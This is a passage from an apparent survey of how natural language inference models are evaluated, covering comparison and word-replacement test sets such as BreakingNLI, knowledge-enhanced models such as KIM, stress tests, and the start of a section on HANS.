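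In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) later tested belief bias on comparisons directly. They gave people and language models an opening such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" and two possible endings, "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". People, whose data were collected in 2023, were highly accurate, and their accuracy did not depend detectably on whether the correct ending was believable. The five language models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, gave the same result. Both people and models did show belief bias on harder logic problems, but on simple comparisons people show nothing like InferSent's drop of 28 to 35 points.

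However, the language models' good scores are weak evidence that they use word order. In the example, both endings begin with "seas", so the one with the opposite adjective must be right. If all the items follow this pattern, a model can choose correctly by looking for an antonym, one of the heuristics that the original dataset was built to expose.

### Is the problem the data or the architecture?

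The retraining results suggest that InferSent failed because of its data, since the same network learned the comparisons once it was trained on examples of them. Dasgupta and colleagues were more doubtful in their 2019 paper than in their 2018 paper that adding examples would work in general. Language allows an unlimited number of sentences, and most words occur in only a few of the contexts where they could occur. If a model ties each word to the contexts where it appeared in training, the training data would have to include every word in every context, which is impossible. They suggest building useful assumptions about language into the network from the start, as human infants seem to have some.

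How a network generalises from incomplete experience thus depends partly on its architecture. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) turned the experiment with the two groups of phrases into a general test in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep", and must then name a green circle. Only colour distinguishes the two examples, so the answer is "dax". Now suppose it has also seen a purple circle labelled "fep". A learner that follows the simplest rule still goes by colour, but one that compares the new object with remembered examples has evidence for both labels, because the green circle matches the "dax" in colour and one "fep" in shape.

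The drop in accuracy from the first situation to the second measures how much a learner depends on remembered examples. The standard neural networks in the study tended to rely on remembered examples. In a simple version with points on a plane, their accuracy dropped more than that of a linear model, which had no drop, but less than that of a model that works purely by similarity.

Transformers, the type of network used in BERT and large language models, gave a different result on the same test. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that a transformer followed the rule completely when it had learned the examples in training. When the examples were only in its input, it relied entirely on similarity, although pretraining on sequences that required rules removed this tendency. So training a neural network on incomplete data doesn't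 inevitably cause the trouble InferSent had with familiar phrases. But these tasks were small and artificial, and they don't show that a transformer trained on SNLI would handle comparisons correctly.

### The comparatives fragment

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, tested BERT on more varied comparisons. A semantic fragment is a small, automatically generated part of a language that targets one kind of meaning. Their comparatives fragment is about people's heights. For example, given the premise "John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is as tall as John", the hypothesis "Erik is taller than Gordon" is neutral because the premise doesn't compare those two.

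Unlike the Comparisons dataset, this one has neutral pairs, and its premises can list up to 15 people, so the first noun alone isn't enough to find the label. It has 3,000 training pairs, 1,000 development pairs and 1,000 test pairs, and the names in the test pairs never occur in training. Richardson and colleagues adapted the templates from earlier work that *A logical-based corpus for cross-lingual evaluation* (2019) also presents. In that work, BERT learned such inferences considerably better than recurrent networks, the family that includes InferSent's LSTM.

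The paper's main table averages the scores over six fragments. Besides comparatives, these cover negation, "and", quantifiers such as "everyone", counting and "if" sentences.

| Model | Before training on fragments | After | Change on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3% | 98.0% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 44.3% | 86.4% | −5.9 points |
| DAM | 42.1% | 71.7% | −6.7 points |

Before the extra training, BERT had been trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. It scored about 91% on SNLI, but on the fragments it was only 13 points above the majority baseline of 34.6%. A hypothesis-only classifier, which had the advantage of training on the fragments, did slightly better than BERT, with 49.3%. That is well above the baseline, so at least some of the fragments contain hypothesis-only clues of their own. We can't tell from these averages whether the comparatives fragment is one of them.

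Richardson and colleagues retrained the models on between 50 and 3,000 fragment examples, trying many settings, such as different learning rates. They kept the version with the best average score across the fragment and the original benchmark. They found that models retrained without this tuning and selection often forgot their original task, as InferSent had after fine-tuning on comparisons. BERT learned nearly everything in the fragments and lost little accuracy on the original benchmark, which fits the finding that InferSent's failure came largely from its training data.

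The results for comparatives also show that architecture can limit what a model learns. ESIM and DAM both lost substantial accuracy on their original benchmark when they trained on this fragment, and DAM never mastered it. Richardson and colleagues attribute DAM's failure to its insensitivity to word order. More examples can't remove that limitation. DAM still scores 86.4% on SNLI in the same study, so a model can evidently do very well on SNLI without being able to learn who is taller than whom.

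### Comparisons in recent language models

Large language models can usually handle a single comparison, so newer tests make the task longer or vary its wording. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Jiang and Zhai gave models a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", one for each pair of neighbours in a line, and asked a yes/no question about the people at the two ends. They then replaced some statements with equivalents like "Bob is behind Amy". The correct answer stays the same, so a model that understands the relation should get both versions right.

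With little or no step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answered at least 94% of the original questions correctly for lines of up to 128 people. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions right, but it got both the original and reworded versions right only 56.8% of the time. A single statement about the person at one end is enough to settle the question, so these errors don't necessarily show a failure at long chains of inference. Reasoning largely removed the problem. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the original lists and 99.4% on the reworded ones, averaged over all lengths up to 1,024.

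Jiang and Zhai also repeated the test with invented words. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning switched off, reached 87.1% with "more zorbic than", about the same as its average for real comparatives such as "taller" and "older". With invented directions such as "vorpward of" and "morpward of", its accuracy on the reworded lists was only 54.6%, close to guessing, even though Jiang and Zhai explained in the prompt that the two were opposites. The familiar frame "more … than" may make "zorbic" easy, since a reader can see how the sentence works without knowing the adjective.

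Word overlap may still mislead some language models. In *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025) tested GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3.1 in mid-2025 on 4,304 Japanese problems. The models often concluded from "Taro is heavier than Hanako" that Taro is heavy, although both could be light. Mikami and colleagues suggest that the shared words caused this error. The models may instead associate "heavier" with heavy people, and the study has no control that separates the two explanations. A reordered hypothesis such as "Hanako is heavier than Taro" would test overlap better, since it keeps all the words and has a clear label.

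## What happens when one word of a familiar sentence is replaced? The BreakingNLI test set

BreakingNLI changes one word of a sentence, unlike the Comparisons dataset, which reorders the same words. Glockner and colleagues made it in 2018 by copying premises from SNLI's training data and replacing one word or short phrase in each copy. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" might become "The man is holding an electric guitar". To label such a pair, a model needs almost no grammar and mainly has to know how the original and replacement words are related, so even DAM, which ignores word order, could in principle do very well.

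Older entailment systems looked up such relations in WordNet. Neural models relied only on their word vectors and training data, yet they did well on SNLI, and giving one of them WordNet's relations had raised its score there by just 0.6 points. Glockner and colleagues built BreakingNLI to find out whether the models had learned the relations by themselves or SNLI seldom required them.

### From a training premise to a labelled pair

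Glockner and colleagues took related words from websites for learners of English and sorted them into 14 categories, including colours, drinks, rooms, countries and synonyms. They picked SNLI training premises that contain one of these words and replaced it with a related one. A synonym or more general word should give an entailment, while an antonym or a different thing of the same kind should give a contradiction. They didn't set out to make neutral pairs.

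Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data and has a GloVe vector, so unseen words can't explain a model's errors. But half of the words occur in fewer than 150 training examples, and "Portugal" occurs in only one, compared with 248,051 for "man".

For countries and nationalities, the researchers chose places that are close geographically or culturally, such as Japan and China or Argentina and Spain. They accepted antonyms from WordNet only if the two words had similar enough GloVe vectors. These rules help keep the new sentences natural, but they also favour word pairs that are hard to tell apart by their vectors.

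Automatic replacement can produce nonsense, for example by turning Michael Jordan into "Michael Syria". Glockner and colleagues therefore discarded a sentence if the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. They showed each remaining pair to three workers on Mechanical Turk, who had passed a qualification test and had a 99% approval rate over at least 1,000 earlier tasks. The workers answered three yes/no questions:

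1. Do the sentences describe the same event?
2. Does the hypothesis add new information to the premise?
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical?

If any worker answered yes to the third question, the researchers dropped the pair. Otherwise they turned each worker's answers into a label. A "no" to the first question counted as a contradiction. A "yes" counted as neutral if the hypothesis added information and as an entailment if it didn't. The majority label among the three workers became the gold label.

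Hugging Face, an online repository of models and datasets, has a copy of BreakingNLI that lists five hypotheses for the saxophone premise.

| "The man is holding …" | Relation to "a saxophone" | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| an electric guitar | another instrument | contradiction |
| an acoustic guitar | another instrument | contradiction |
| a french horn | another instrument | contradiction |
| a piano | another instrument | contradiction |
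| an instrument | more general term | entailment |

To make the first of these, the program replaces "saxophone" with "electric guitar" and changes "a" to "an". Sequences such as "an electric" are common in Wikipedia, so the sentence passes the filter. The workers then decide whether the two sentences describe the same event. The man could be holding both instruments, but under SNLI's convention the premise mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene, so the events differ and the pair is a contradiction. If "a saxophone" is replaced with "an instrument", the event is the same and the hypothesis adds no information, so the pair is an entailment.

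A few replacements unintentionally produced neutral pairs. For example, a couple drinking wine may be drinking champagne, but that detail appears only in the hypothesis.

### How reliable are the labels?

The finished set has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. Glockner and colleagues measured the workers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

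κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of votes that agree and Pₑ is the share that would agree by luck. Kappa is 0.61 for BreakingNLI and 0.67 for SNLI's test set, which seems to mean that people found the new pairs harder to label. But most of the difference comes from the mix of labels. If the individual votes were distributed like the gold labels, two random votes on BreakingNLI would agree about 78% of the time, against 33% on SNLI. Solving for P gives raw agreement of about 91% on BreakingNLI and 78% on SNLI.

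Estimated human accuracy is also higher on BreakingNLI (94.1%) than on SNLI (87.7%). In the notes published with the data for *Breaking NLI*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) explain that only an earlier version of the paper by Gong and colleagues describes how the SNLI figure was estimated.

Some labels are still doubtful. For a premise about a small dog sleeping on the couch, the dataset lists "A great dog is sleeping on the couch" as a contradiction. Another contradiction is "An early women is looking at the sun", where the premise has "an old women". The Wikipedia filter checks only neighbouring words, and "early women" occurs normally in phrases like "early women writers".

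In the vegetable category, at least five of the 109 pairs come from one premise about a man playing Scrabble with carrots, celery, onions, limes, apples and cauliflower. The test set labels replacing the celery with eggplant a contradiction, although the premise's list may be incomplete. Errors in a small category can easily depend on one or two premises like this.

### The results in 2018

Glockner and colleagues tested DAM, ESIM, the Residual-Stacked-Encoder and KIM. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder, by Nie and Bansal, encodes the two sentences separately, as InferSent does, but with several LSTM layers. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017) introduced KIM, the Knowledge-based Inference Model, which adds WordNet relations to ESIM.

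Their WordNet baseline, which involves no training, looks up the original word and its replacement and ignores the rest of the sentence. It predicts "entailment" if the words are synonyms or the replacement is more general, "neutral" if the replacement is more specific, and "contradiction" if the words are antonyms or share a more general term at most two steps up in WordNet. A pair with none of these relations counts as an error.

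| System | SNLI test | BreakingNLI | BreakingNLI, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | BreakingNLI, trained on SNLI and SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% | 60.1% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% | 67.7% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | – | – |
| WordNet baseline | – | 85.8% | – | – |

The three models without WordNet lost between 22 and 33 points on pairs that people find easier than SNLI's, while KIM, which uses WordNet, lost only 5. KIM beats ESIM by less than a point on SNLI but by 18 points on BreakingNLI. The gain on SNLI is evidently small because its test set seldom requires the knowledge that WordNet supplies, not because KIM uses WordNet poorly.

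Adding MultiNLI to the training data helped all three models. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data, which almost doubled. Adding SciTail, a dataset of school science statements, made two of the models slightly worse. Glockner and colleagues suspect that SciTail differs too much from SNLI. One notable difference is that SciTail has only entailment and neutral pairs, so it has no contradictions from which a model could learn that two countries or two colours exclude each other.

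### Colours are easy, ordinals almost impossible

Results differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. The table below includes results for InferSent, which Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann later trained on SNLI and tested on the same pairs in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018). RSE is the Residual-Stacked-Encoder.

| Category | Pairs | DAM | ESIM | RSE | InferSent | KIM | WordNet baseline |
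|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours (red, blue) | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Antonyms (loves, dislikes) | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 51.6% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% | 77.2% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
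| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 99.6% | 92.1% | 70.5% |

Almost all synonym pairs are entailments, and most pairs in every other category are contradictions. Glockner and colleagues point out that the models do well on words that are frequent in SNLI. Colours are common in captions, and workers often changed one to write a false caption. Planets rarely appear in photographs of everyday scenes, so captions seldom mention them.

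DAM and ESIM beat the WordNet baseline by a wide margin on synonyms, but both failed on many antonyms, so they probably weren't distinguishing synonyms from antonyms. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the models predicted "entailment" because the two sentences are nearly identical. That prediction is correct for every synonym.

InferSent and ESIM both score 65.6% overall, but ESIM does better on antonyms and InferSent does far better on the narrower categories of countries and planets. Talman and colleagues suggest that InferSent may have overfitted to prominent examples of these two categories in the training data. Their model, a sentence encoder with three LSTM layers, reached 81.2% on countries and 65.1% overall.

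All three sentence encoders recognised at least two thirds of the country replacements, whereas DAM and ESIM, which align words across the pair, recognised at most a quarter. Alignment may be a handicap, because a model that aligns "Mexico" with "Peru" as its closest match can easily treat the two as equivalent. But that wouldn't explain why the encoders did so badly on ordinals, and the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

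InferSent's 51.6% on antonyms also casts doubt on Dasgupta and colleagues' explanation that its errors on comparisons came from a general antonym rule. If InferSent had learned such a rule, it should have labelled most of BreakingNLI's antonym pairs correctly. It may have learned the rule only for particular pairs of words.

### Words with similar vectors

Glockner and colleagues suspected that models confuse countries and ordinals because the words have similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) had shown that even opposites can have very similar GloVe vectors. The words closest to "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly" but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The closest to "British" are "American" and "Australian".

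When two words have similar vectors, swapping one for the other can make a contradiction look like a paraphrase to a model such as DAM. In one of Glockner and colleagues' examples, a man starts his day in India in the premise and in Malaysia in the hypothesis. DAM aligns the two countries and compares their vectors, which are almost as close as those of two synonyms. Its word vectors stay fixed during training, so the network that compares the aligned words would have to learn to distinguish the two countries.

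To test this explanation, they grouped the contradictory word pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They left out replacements of more than one word.

| Cosine similarity of the two words | DAM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 42.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 29.7% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20.2% |

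Accuracy falls steadily as the words become more similar. But even in the least similar group, DAM gets fewer than half of the pairs right, so similarity isn't the only cause of the errors. Fixed vectors can't fully explain the low country scores either, because ESIM adjusts its vectors during training and still classifies only 25.4% of the country replacements correctly.

### Words seen together in training

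ESIM can learn that two words exclude each other if the pair appears in enough training examples labelled "contradiction". Each such example with "man" in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis can adjust the two words' vectors so that the model is more likely to predict contradiction the next time. For each word pair in BreakingNLI, Glockner and colleagues counted the training examples with this label that have the original word in the premise and the replacement in the hypothesis.

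| Training contradictions with the word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

Even a few examples make a large difference. Glockner and colleagues conclude that ESIM can learn word relations but needs explicit examples, and they call this way of learning very inefficient. A list of n mutually exclusive words has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so 50 countries have 2,450. A person needs to be told only once that Peru is a country, but five contradictions for each pair would take more than 12,000 training examples for countries alone.

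The analysis compares different word pairs and doesn't change the training data, so frequency may not cause the whole increase. Common pairs consist of common words, and the model also learns better vectors and typical contexts for those. But Sanchez Carmona and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept the words the same. They took sentence pairs that differed only by an antonym, as in BreakingNLI, and swapped the antonyms between the two sentences. ESIM and DAM both scored over 95% before the swap. Afterwards, on the 40 pairs whose antonyms never occur in that order in training, ESIM got 57.5% right and DAM 50.0%.

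The reversed pairs contain the same words, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain this drop. The models seem to have linked the label to two words in a fixed order. This association is much like an artifact, because it comes from the pairs that workers happened to write and can give the right answer for familiar words without capturing much of their meaning.

### Always answering "contradiction" scores 87.4%

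Glockner and colleagues compared the models with WordNet but not with a majority baseline. Since 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions, a program that always answers "contradiction" without reading either sentence gets

7,164 / 8,193 = 87.4%.

A model that knew nothing about how words are related could score 87.4% on BreakingNLI by always choosing the most common label. That is better than every system tested, including KIM and the WordNet baseline, and less than seven points below the estimate for people. High accuracy on BreakingNLI is therefore poor evidence that a model has this knowledge. Low accuracy also needs more explanation, because a model could have avoided it without knowing anything about the words.

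Averaging over the two kinds of pairs gives a better comparison. The next table, based on the published category scores, separates the synonym pairs, which are nearly all entailments, from the other 7,299 pairs, about 98% of which are contradictions. The row for the constant answer assumes that no synonym pair is a contradiction.

| System | Synonyms | All other pairs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
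| Always "contradiction" | 0% | 98% | 49% |
| DAM | 97.5% | 46% | 72% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.1% | 59% | 73% |
| WordNet baseline | 70.5% | 88% | 79% |
| ESIM | 99.7% | 61% | 81% |
| KIM | 92.1% | 82% | 87% |

By this measure, all five systems do better than always giving the same answer, and ESIM is slightly ahead of the WordNet baseline, which has trouble with synonyms that WordNet doesn't list. KIM is still well ahead of ESIM. The claim that ESIM lacks knowledge it could use therefore still holds after the correction, but the 22-point drop from SNLI to BreakingNLI doesn't measure how much knowledge is missing.

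Missing knowledge alone can't account for the lowest scores. A model that didn't know how "fifth" and "16th" are related and guessed at random among the three labels would get about a third of the ordinals right. DAM got 2.1% right, or 14 out of 663. To do so much worse than guessing, it must have favoured the wrong labels.

Li and Sethy (2019) report results by label in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*. One of their models, which aligns words much as DAM and ESIM do but uses a newer type of network, scored 87.4% on SNLI and 48.2% on BreakingNLI. On BreakingNLI, it recognised 98% of the entailments but only 41% of the contradictions, and only 32% of the pairs it labelled as entailments were correct.

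We can estimate the model's answers from these figures. It found about 960 of the 982 entailments. If these were 32% of its "entailment" answers, it gave that answer about 3,000 times, and about 2,000 of those pairs were really contradictions. That leaves roughly 2,200 contradictions that it called neutral.

| Model's answer to the 7,164 contradictions | Approximate number | Share |
|---|---|---|
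| Contradiction | 2,900 | 41% |
| Neutral | 2,200 | 31% |
| Entailment | 2,000 | 28% |

The model therefore answered "contradiction" too rarely and divided most of its errors fairly evenly between "entailment" and "neutral", rather than labeling every near copy an entailment. It could have learned this from SNLI's training data, where contradictions are rare among the pairs with the highest word overlap. The sentences in each BreakingNLI pair also share nearly all their words, but 87.4% of the pairs are contradictions.

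Both explanations probably apply. For a familiar pair such as "red" and "blue", the models recognise the contradiction even though the sentences are almost identical. When they don't recognise the relation between the words, the high overlap makes them more likely to predict "entailment" or "neutral". Lack of knowledge explains why scores on colours and ordinals differ so much, and the effect of overlap explains why scores on ordinals can be far below chance. Retraining a model on SNLI with more contradictions among the nearly identical sentence pairs, but no new word pairs, would help to separate the two effects.

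Some of the neutral answers would be correct without SNLI's same-event convention, since the man in India and the man in Malaysia could be two different people. It is fair to expect a model trained on SNLI to follow the convention, but a model that has learned that India and Malaysia are different countries could still answer neutral.

Glockner and colleagues warn in a footnote that BreakingNLI's bias towards contradiction makes it unsuitable for training or as a main evaluation set for NLI. They recommend using it alongside SNLI's test set to check how well a model handles word relations. Even for this purpose, results should be reported by label, because a model could otherwise improve its score just by answering "contradiction" more often.

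### What changes when a model gets outside knowledge?

KIM gives a more direct test of whether knowledge of word relations is what the other models lack, since it is ESIM with such knowledge added. For every premise word i and hypothesis word j, Chen and colleagues look up five relations in WordNet and store them as five numbers, r_ij:

- **Synonymy** is 1 if the words are synonyms.
- **Antonymy** is 1 if they are antonyms, such as "wet" and "dry".
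- **Hypernymy** is 1 − n/8 if the hypothesis word is a more general term n steps up from the premise word. For "dog" and "canid", one step apart, it is 0.875.
- **Hyponymy** is the same measure in the opposite direction.
- **Co-hyponymy** is 1 if the words are different things of the same kind, such as "dog" and "wolf".

A relation that doesn't apply has the value 0. KIM uses the five numbers in three places. The first is the score that determines which words the model aligns:

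e_ij = aᵢ · bⱼ + λ if WordNet lists a relation between the words, and aᵢ · bⱼ otherwise.

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the vectors of the two words in context, and λ is a tuned constant. KIM then passes the relations between aligned words to the network that compares those words. KIM also gives more weight to words with a relevant relation when it combines the comparisons into a result for the whole sentence.

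Chen and colleagues tested these additions separately on small amounts of training data. With about 4,000 SNLI pairs, ESIM alone reached 62.4%. Changing only the alignment raised this to 66.6%, only the comparison to 70.3%, and only the final weighting to 63.4%. All three together gave 72.6%. With 4% of the training data or more, only the relations in the comparison step brought a significant gain. This is consistent with the idea that ESIM, given enough examples, can learn from SNLI itself many of the relations the dataset requires.

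In one SNLI test pair, the premise describes a person standing in a wheat field and the hypothesis describes a person in a corn field. ESIM predicted "entailment". KIM, whose input includes the information that wheat and corn are both cereals, correctly predicted "contradiction".

KIM beat ESIM in 13 of BreakingNLI's 14 categories, but scored 7.6 points lower on synonyms. It also got only 3 of the 60 planet examples right, while the WordNet baseline got them all. The baseline accepts a shared general term up to two steps away, whereas KIM's co-hyponymy relation requires the words to have the same immediate general term. KIM may therefore have received no useful information about planets, or it may not have learned to use that information for such rare words.

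Li and Sethy used the same five relations in a simpler way. Their models contain several attention heads, each of which computes its own alignment between words. They assigned one relation to each of five heads and added a constant to the head's score whenever two words had that relation. The head for antonyms, for example, links "wet" to "dry" more strongly. The constant doesn't determine the label, so the later layers have to learn what the link implies about it.

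This raised their aligning model's accuracy on BreakingNLI from 48.2% to 81.3%. The model recognised 80% of the contradictions, up from 41%, and 92% of the entailments, down from 98%. The gain therefore came almost entirely from contradictions, but the model wasn't calling everything a contradiction. Its average over the two labels rose from about 70% to 86%, whereas always giving the same answer would average 50%.

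Li and Sethy also checked whether the model has to train with the added knowledge. When they trained a model normally and added the WordNet links only for the test, it scored 51.0%. When they trained it with the links and then removed them, it scored 57.2%, and its accuracy on SNLI fell to 79.6%. The model evidently learned to depend on the links, which are of little use to a model that hasn't trained with them.

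Glockner and colleagues built their pairs from synonyms, antonyms, more general words and words for things of the same kind, and KIM and the models by Li and Sethy receive exactly these relations. The gains therefore show that this information is useful for BreakingNLI, but not that a model can work out relations that no database lists.

In *pair2vec*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2018) tried to obtain the same knowledge without a database. They trained a network to produce a vector for each pair of words, rather than for each word, from the text around them when they occur close together. "Hot" and "cold" appear in phrases such as "too hot or too cold" and "neither hot nor cold", which suggest that they are opposites. "Crop" and "wheat" appear in phrases such as "dry crop, such as wheat", which suggest that wheat is a kind of crop. The network was trained on 96 million sentences from Wikipedia.

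Joshi and colleagues then gave ESIM the vectors for the word pairs it aligns. They trained all the models in this comparison on SNLI and MultiNLI together.

| System | BreakingNLI |
|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.0% |
| WordNet baseline | 85.8% |
| Always "contradiction" | 87.4% |
| KIM | 87.7% |
| ESIM with pair2vec | 92.9% |

KIM scores only 0.3 points above the constant answer here, but ESIM with pair2vec clearly beats that baseline, with 92.9%. Even a model that gets every contradiction right has to label at least 450 entailment or neutral pairs correctly to reach that score. Ordinary text therefore contains much of the knowledge that BreakingNLI tests, although it is hard to use through single-word vectors. Pretrained encoders such as BERT also learn from ordinary text, and *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (2019) concludes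 from their results on this set that they capture word-level inference too.

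## What did other stress tests of entailment models find?

BreakingNLI and the Comparisons dataset each cover a narrow kind of inference, and their first results came mainly from models trained on SNLI. Three other sets of tests from 2018 and 2019 cover more kinds of sentences. Two of them used models trained on MultiNLI, so the failures they found can't be specific to photo captions.

### Adding a phrase that should make no difference

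To design the tests in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues sorted 100 errors made by the best model of the time into types. They then wrote programs to produce many sentence pairs for each type. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits them with introducing the term "stress test".

In one example, the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent". The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true". The length test instead adds "and true is true" to the premise five times. These phrases are always true, so the correct label stays the same. A spelling test introduces a typo, such as "ordets" for "orders". The last two tests require knowledge of antonyms and reasoning about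 quantities, respectively.

The table gives the accuracy of three of the six models tested, on genres that appear in the training data (the numbers test has only one version).

| Test | Nie and Bansal's stacked encoder | InferSent | Bag-of-words model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered MultiNLI pairs | 74.2% | 70.3% | 63.5% |
| Word overlap ("and true is true") | 47.2% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Negation ("and false is not true") | 39.5% | 46.8% | 43.7% |
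| Length (five additions to the premise) | 48.2% | 58.7% | 48.0% |
| Spelling | 51.1% | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Antonyms | 15.1% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| Numbers | 21.2% | 28.8% | 30.3% |

Of the six models, the stacked encoder was the most accurate on ordinary MultiNLI pairs but the least accurate on four of the six stress tests.

The negation test targets models' habit of answering "contradiction" when the input contains a word like "not". The models do seem to have this habit, but it explains only part of their drop in accuracy. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowers the stacked encoder's accuracy by 27 points, while the version with "not" lowers it by 35. Across all six models, the negated phrase lowers accuracy by 3 to 10 points more than the phrase without negation, and this difference is a better estimate of the effect of negation than the whole drop.

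The length test adds meaningless text to the premise and leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so it would not affect the score of a hypothesis-only classifier. The six models lost between 10 and 26 points, so they must have been using the premise, but in a way that meaningless text could disrupt.

The antonym and number tests have flaws of their own. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) points out that every pair in the antonym test is a contradiction, so a program that always gives that answer scores 100%. The models scored between 6% and 36%, which means they usually did not choose "contradiction" when one sentence was a near copy of the other. The number test has a strong artifact, since 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Labeling all of them neutral gets a third of the dataset right, and a program with three such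 rules gets more than 80% right without any arithmetic.

### Rearranging the words of a caption

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, kept the words and changed how they combine, as Dasgupta and colleagues had done with comparisons. They worked with ordinary SNLI captions and made two kinds of change:

- **Subject–object swap.** The program exchanges the subject and object of a premise to make the hypothesis, so "A man pushes a woman" would become "A woman pushes a man". The intended label is contradiction. There are 971 such pairs.
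- **Moved adjective.** The program adds an adjective to one noun in the premise and to a different noun in the hypothesis. "A black cat sits by a dog" and "A cat sits by a black dog" would form such a pair, and the intended label is neutral. There are 1,783 of these. The program only uses adjectives that describe both nouns somewhere in SNLI.

They trained seven models on SNLI and asked people to label 100 pairs of each kind.

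| | Swaps labelled entailment | Swaps labelled correctly | Moved adjectives labelled entailment | Moved adjectives labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Stacked encoder | 92.5% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| ESIM | 96.4% | 2.1% | 85.6% | 4.8% |
| DIIN | 84.9% | 4.5% | 55.0% | 44.6% |
| People | 2% | 84% | 10% | 88% |

DAM ignores word order, so it was bound to fail, but ESIM did hardly any better. Nie and colleagues attribute DIIN's success with adjectives to its convolutional layers, which process neighbouring words together and so can capture which noun an adjective modifies. Judging by the human answers, about one in seven of the intended labels is debatable, but the disagreement is mostly between contradiction and neutral, and hardly anyone thought that a swapped sentence followed from the original.

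This weakness barely lowers accuracy on SNLI itself. When the researchers shuffled the words of every training sentence, ESIM still labeled 86.8% of the unshuffled development pairs correctly, compared with 88.2% after normal training.

They then looked for existing pairs on which word order does matter. They trained a simple classifier on which content words occur in the premise, which occur in the hypothesis, and which pairs of words occur across the two. For a pair x with the correct label c*, they defined the lexically misleading score as the highest probability that this classifier gives to a wrong label:

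LMS(x, c*) = max p(c | x), over all labels c other than c*.

A score near 1 means that the words strongly suggest the wrong answer. For example, the premise "Two people are sitting in a station" entails the hypothesis "A couple of people are inside and not standing", but the classifier gives contradiction a probability of 96% because it matches "sitting" with "standing" and the hypothesis contains "not". In SNLI's development set, 999 pairs score at least 0.7.

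| | All development pairs | The 999 misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.2% | 55.3% |
| ESIM trained on shuffled words | 86.8% | 45.5% |
| ESIM with its LSTMs removed | 82.4% | 40.5% |
| Most frequent label | 33.8% | 43.3% |
| People | 88.3% | 80.8% |

ESIM gets about 136 more answers right on the whole development set with normal training than with shuffled training, and about 98 of those come from the 999 misleading pairs. The selection therefore finds most of the cases where word order helps. It resembles the Hard subset of Gururangan and colleagues, except that the filtering classifier also sees the premise. Like that subset, it tends to collect pairs with doubtful labels, but these can't be the main reason for ESIM's 33-point drop, since people lose only 8 points. Small differences between models are less informative. A version of ESIM that follows each sentence's grammatical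 structure scored 57.5%, and although it beat ESIM by only 22 pairs, Nie and colleagues credit its use of syntax.

### HANS and its three heuristics

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) started with rules they suspected models of following. They then generated a dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which those rules give the correct label for only half of the pairs.

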